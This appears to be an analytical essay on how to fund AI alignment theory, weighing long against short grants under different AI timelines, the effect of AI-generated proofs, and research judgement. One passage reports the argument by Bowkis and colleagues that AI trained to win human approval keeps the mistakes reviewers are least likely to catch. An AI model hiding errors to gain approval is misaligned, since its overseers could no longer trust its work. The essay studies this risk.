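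The stop button problem has no agreed formal statement. Suppose a theorist defines a safe program as one that never acts to disable its button, and proves that a certain design meets the definition. Lean would confirm the proof, but a factory program that lets the button's wiring rot also meets the definition, because it does nothing to the button. Somebody has to notice what the definition leaves out, and checking the proof can't show that nothing else is missing.

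Theorists sometimes cannot say what kind of thing they want to define. A commenter in the discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* gives the example of counterlogicals, which concern what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. A program that reasons about its own choices seems to need them. If its code provably outputs "wait", the statement that it outputs "act" is mathematically false, but the program still has to work out what would happen if it acted. Theorists must argue about which properties a good answer should have before there is anything to prove.

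*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may not. It classes judging what a result implies for a real AI system and choosing which directions to pursue as fuzzy. Researchers in other sciences face fuzzy problems too, but can usually correct their mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. In alignment, a mistake might not be discovered until a dangerous system has been released.

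Success in alignment theory is hard to judge, which weakens the late reward in Manso's contract. A funder could pay for theorems, which are easy to verify, but theorists would then look for definitions that make theorems easy to prove. Holmström and Milgrom warned of this problem with rewarding measurable output, and it matters more as AI makes theorems easier to produce. The funder could instead pay for success as judged by experts, but experts disagree. Sequent's founders suggest a partial solution, which is to test theory by experiment wherever possible. Their proofs will concern simplified systems, so experiments can add something even when a proof has been checked. ARC has worked this way. The approach would suit theorists whose ideas make predictions about today's models, but it would do little for someone thinking about counterlogicals.

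### A payoff in 2031

Howard Hughes investigators took four to five years to pull ahead of the prize winners. On that pattern, awards starting in January 2027 would show their value around 2031. Sequent's founders think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive in the next few years. Five theorists who joined them in September study the foundations of how minds reason and choose. One of them, Gillen, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that such work is "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence comes soon.

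How much the date matters depends on how likely a funder thinks it is that powerful AI will arrive early. The table assumes that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that research finished after it arrives is worth nothing.

| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds of arrival by | Chance that a five-year payoff comes in time | Value a five-year payoff needs, relative to a six-month one |
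|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Late 2028 | 17% | 5 times |
| 10% | Mid-2033 | 59% | 1.6 times |
| 3% | About 2049 | 86% | 1.15 times |

Someone with the long timeline in the bottom row can almost ignore the delay and choose between grants on other grounds. On the short timeline in the top row, the delay matters a great deal. A funder paying in yearly instalments would also expect to pay out only about 55% of a five-year award before powerful AI arrived, and could have used the rest to fund more people at the start.

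The delay may differ for theorists, who have no laboratory to retool. They can change subject quickly, but progress on the new subject can still be slow. ARC took about three years to get from a thought experiment about a stolen diamond to a precise conjecture about circuits.

Even a funder who expects powerful AI soon has some reason to pay for slow work. In *Returning to ARC*, written in summer 2026, Paul Christiano explains why he went back to lead the organisation. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then delay further development for months or years, though he doubts the delay could last four years. Everyone would be busy with emergencies, so ideas that theorists had already worked out would be worth more than ideas they had not yet started on.

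Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If its approach fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is unusually quick for theory, and ARC can expect it because its researchers had already spent years making the approach specific. A funder who offered a newcomer one year on the same terms would probably learn much less.

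EA Funds also argues for speed, citing the view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field has enough organisations to use the money it expects to receive. This is a reason to make small first grants quickly, but mainly to people who want to found organisations.

### When proofs are cheap

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but called problem-solving only a proxy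 for understanding.

In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes a move from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". Developers can train AI on proofs because mathematicians agree on whether a proof is correct, but they do not agree on which mathematics is interesting. Tao also points out that most frontier problems remain unsolved, however much computing power people use.

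If proofs are abundant, perhaps the scarce skill is choosing what to prove. Even without AI, good definitions can make a theorem much easier to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one theorem, the author's second-best result, took only a few pages once the preliminaries were right. Africa (2026) reached the same conclusion about alignment in March, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* Of the five research agendas Africa considered, three had explicitly not found the right precise questions. Africa advised funders to stop paying for routine technical work and to invest in people with good judgement. Africa also expected AI to make the search for precise questions perhaps twice as productive, with no leap for 18 months.

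Africa was less accurate about mathematics. The note predicted that AI would automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental work, so human theorists would stay essential for longer. The theorems of that autumn came sooner than this suggests. The forecast about judgement could also be wrong, although it has firmer grounds, because nobody can reliably score judgement for a model to learn from.

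Thinking up problems is already easy with AI. One mathematician in the *Feeling the Doom* discussion had collected more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety generated by Claude and GPT. Judging which problems matter is harder. Baig and colleagues tested models on pairs of proposals where a researcher had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it thought briefly and 60% when it thought for as long as it could, so the gap between models and researchers may close.

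Some researchers expect AI to do more of the conceptual work in alignment. *Alignment is not solved* suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the results. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, for several alignment failures that benchmarks could measure, AI agents had found better fixes than experienced researchers had proposed. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before, and that groups of mathematicians can learn to interpret AI's results as they do long human proofs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats conceptual work as the last part to automate, with help from AI on everything else.

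Trying many things and filtering works only if the filter is good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI to win human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes, so ten agreeing results could be little better evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues also write that as automation advances, human researchers will be in a position like that of a funding body judging the output of a grant. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, now leads research at Resolution, which is trying to automate alignment theory anyway.

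Now that proofs take less work, technical skill alone is a weaker reason to fund someone than it was in 2025, and a person with good ideas who struggles to prove things is a stronger candidate. If a theorist can learn in a day that her definition doesn't give the theorem she wanted, she can also try many more definitions in a six-month grant, although she still has to work out for herself whether any of them captures the problem.

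People have mostly learned to judge theorems by proving them. The medallists' declaration says that years of training develop the ability to form new questions as well as produce answers. Sequent's founders do not currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and admit that this may harm early-career researchers. If every funder pays only people who already have good judgement, it isn't clear how others will develop it.

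### Working alone

Howard Hughes investigators met one another every year and had colleagues at their universities. They could also learn from experiments that an idea was wrong, even if no colleague noticed. A theorist whose definition is flawed may get no such signal. In Manso's model, a researcher who is not told how an attempt went does best to choose safe work. Feedback therefore probably matters more in alignment theory than it did in the Hughes study, and small grants usually provide less of it.

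The founders of Sequent give this as a main reason for putting theorists in one organisation. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months get six exchanges, while a weekly seminar gives about 150. The five theorists who joined Sequent in September include Sam Eisenstat, whose own programme the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025. Gillen says the team hopes to use AI to speed up its research, but isn't sure how much it will help.

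Colleagues can also make each other think too much alike. Sequent's founders think safety research inside the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they plan to give their own research directors a good deal of independence to avoid this. Someone on a grant can spend years on a question that everyone around them considers hopeless. Still, the discussions that Baig and colleagues arranged did more than make people conform, because afterward the confident researchers agreed more often with researchers who had not been part of the same conversation.

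### Ten people or a hundred

Suppose a funder has $10 million and a theorist costs $200,000 a year. The money buys 50 years of work, or 100 half-years, enough for ten people for five years or a hundred people for six months. Which plan is better depends on how much a person gains by continuing and how much people differ. If every half-year had the same small chance of a breakthrough, regardless of who worked it or what came before, the plans would be equally good.

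The researcher in Manso's model has a known method that succeeds half the time and an untested one that succeeds 30% of the time at first, but what she learns from trying it raises her later average to 62%. If each period is six months, ten people with ten periods each can expect about 59 successes in total if they explore (10 × (0.3 + 9 × 0.62)). A hundred people with one period each can expect 30 if they explore and 50 if they don't. They have no later period in which to use what they learn, so they should use the known method unless the funder pays them for trying or someone else can build on the results.

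The funder does learn about people from a hundred short grants. Suppose one candidate in ten would do important work if given five years, and nobody can tell which in advance. Ten long awards reach one such person on average, with a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of reaching none. A hundred short grants reach ten on average, but the money runs out before any of them has time to do the work.

The funder could split the money, paying 40 people for six months ($4 million) and then the best six for another five years ($6 million). Whether this beats ten long awards depends on the review at six months:

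| How much more often reviewers approve strong candidates than others | Strong candidates among the six |
|---|---|
| No more often | 0.6 |
| 1.8 times as often | 1.0 |
| 3 times as often | 1.5 |

The trial has to make reviewers nearly twice as likely to approve a strong candidate as a weak one just to match the ten awards made without it. After six months a theorist will rarely have a result, so reviewers would have to judge how she reasons and whether she notices the holes in her own definitions. Good judges can probably learn something from that, but they would need time to talk to 40 people. *TASTE* suggests that a few minutes with a written document isn't enough.

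Each plan also has risks that aren't counted in the arithmetic. One bad choice among the ten costs $1 million, and if a gifted student becomes interested in 2028, the money will already be committed until the end of 2031. If AI timelines are short, most of the benefit comes too late. Some of the hundred would have left jobs or degrees for six months' pay, and the funder would have nothing left for those who did well unless it had raised more money by then. Their grants could still pay for work that was nearly finished, or help people find out whether theory suits them.

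A $10 million funder also has to compete for theorists. Resolution's grant is sixteen times as large, and Sequent's founders aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, though they admitted that experienced researchers were already scarce. Many of the ten most obvious candidates may soon have jobs there or at ARC, which also plans to grow. The funder would then have to choose among people it knows less about, which makes a trial more useful and a five-year commitment riskier.
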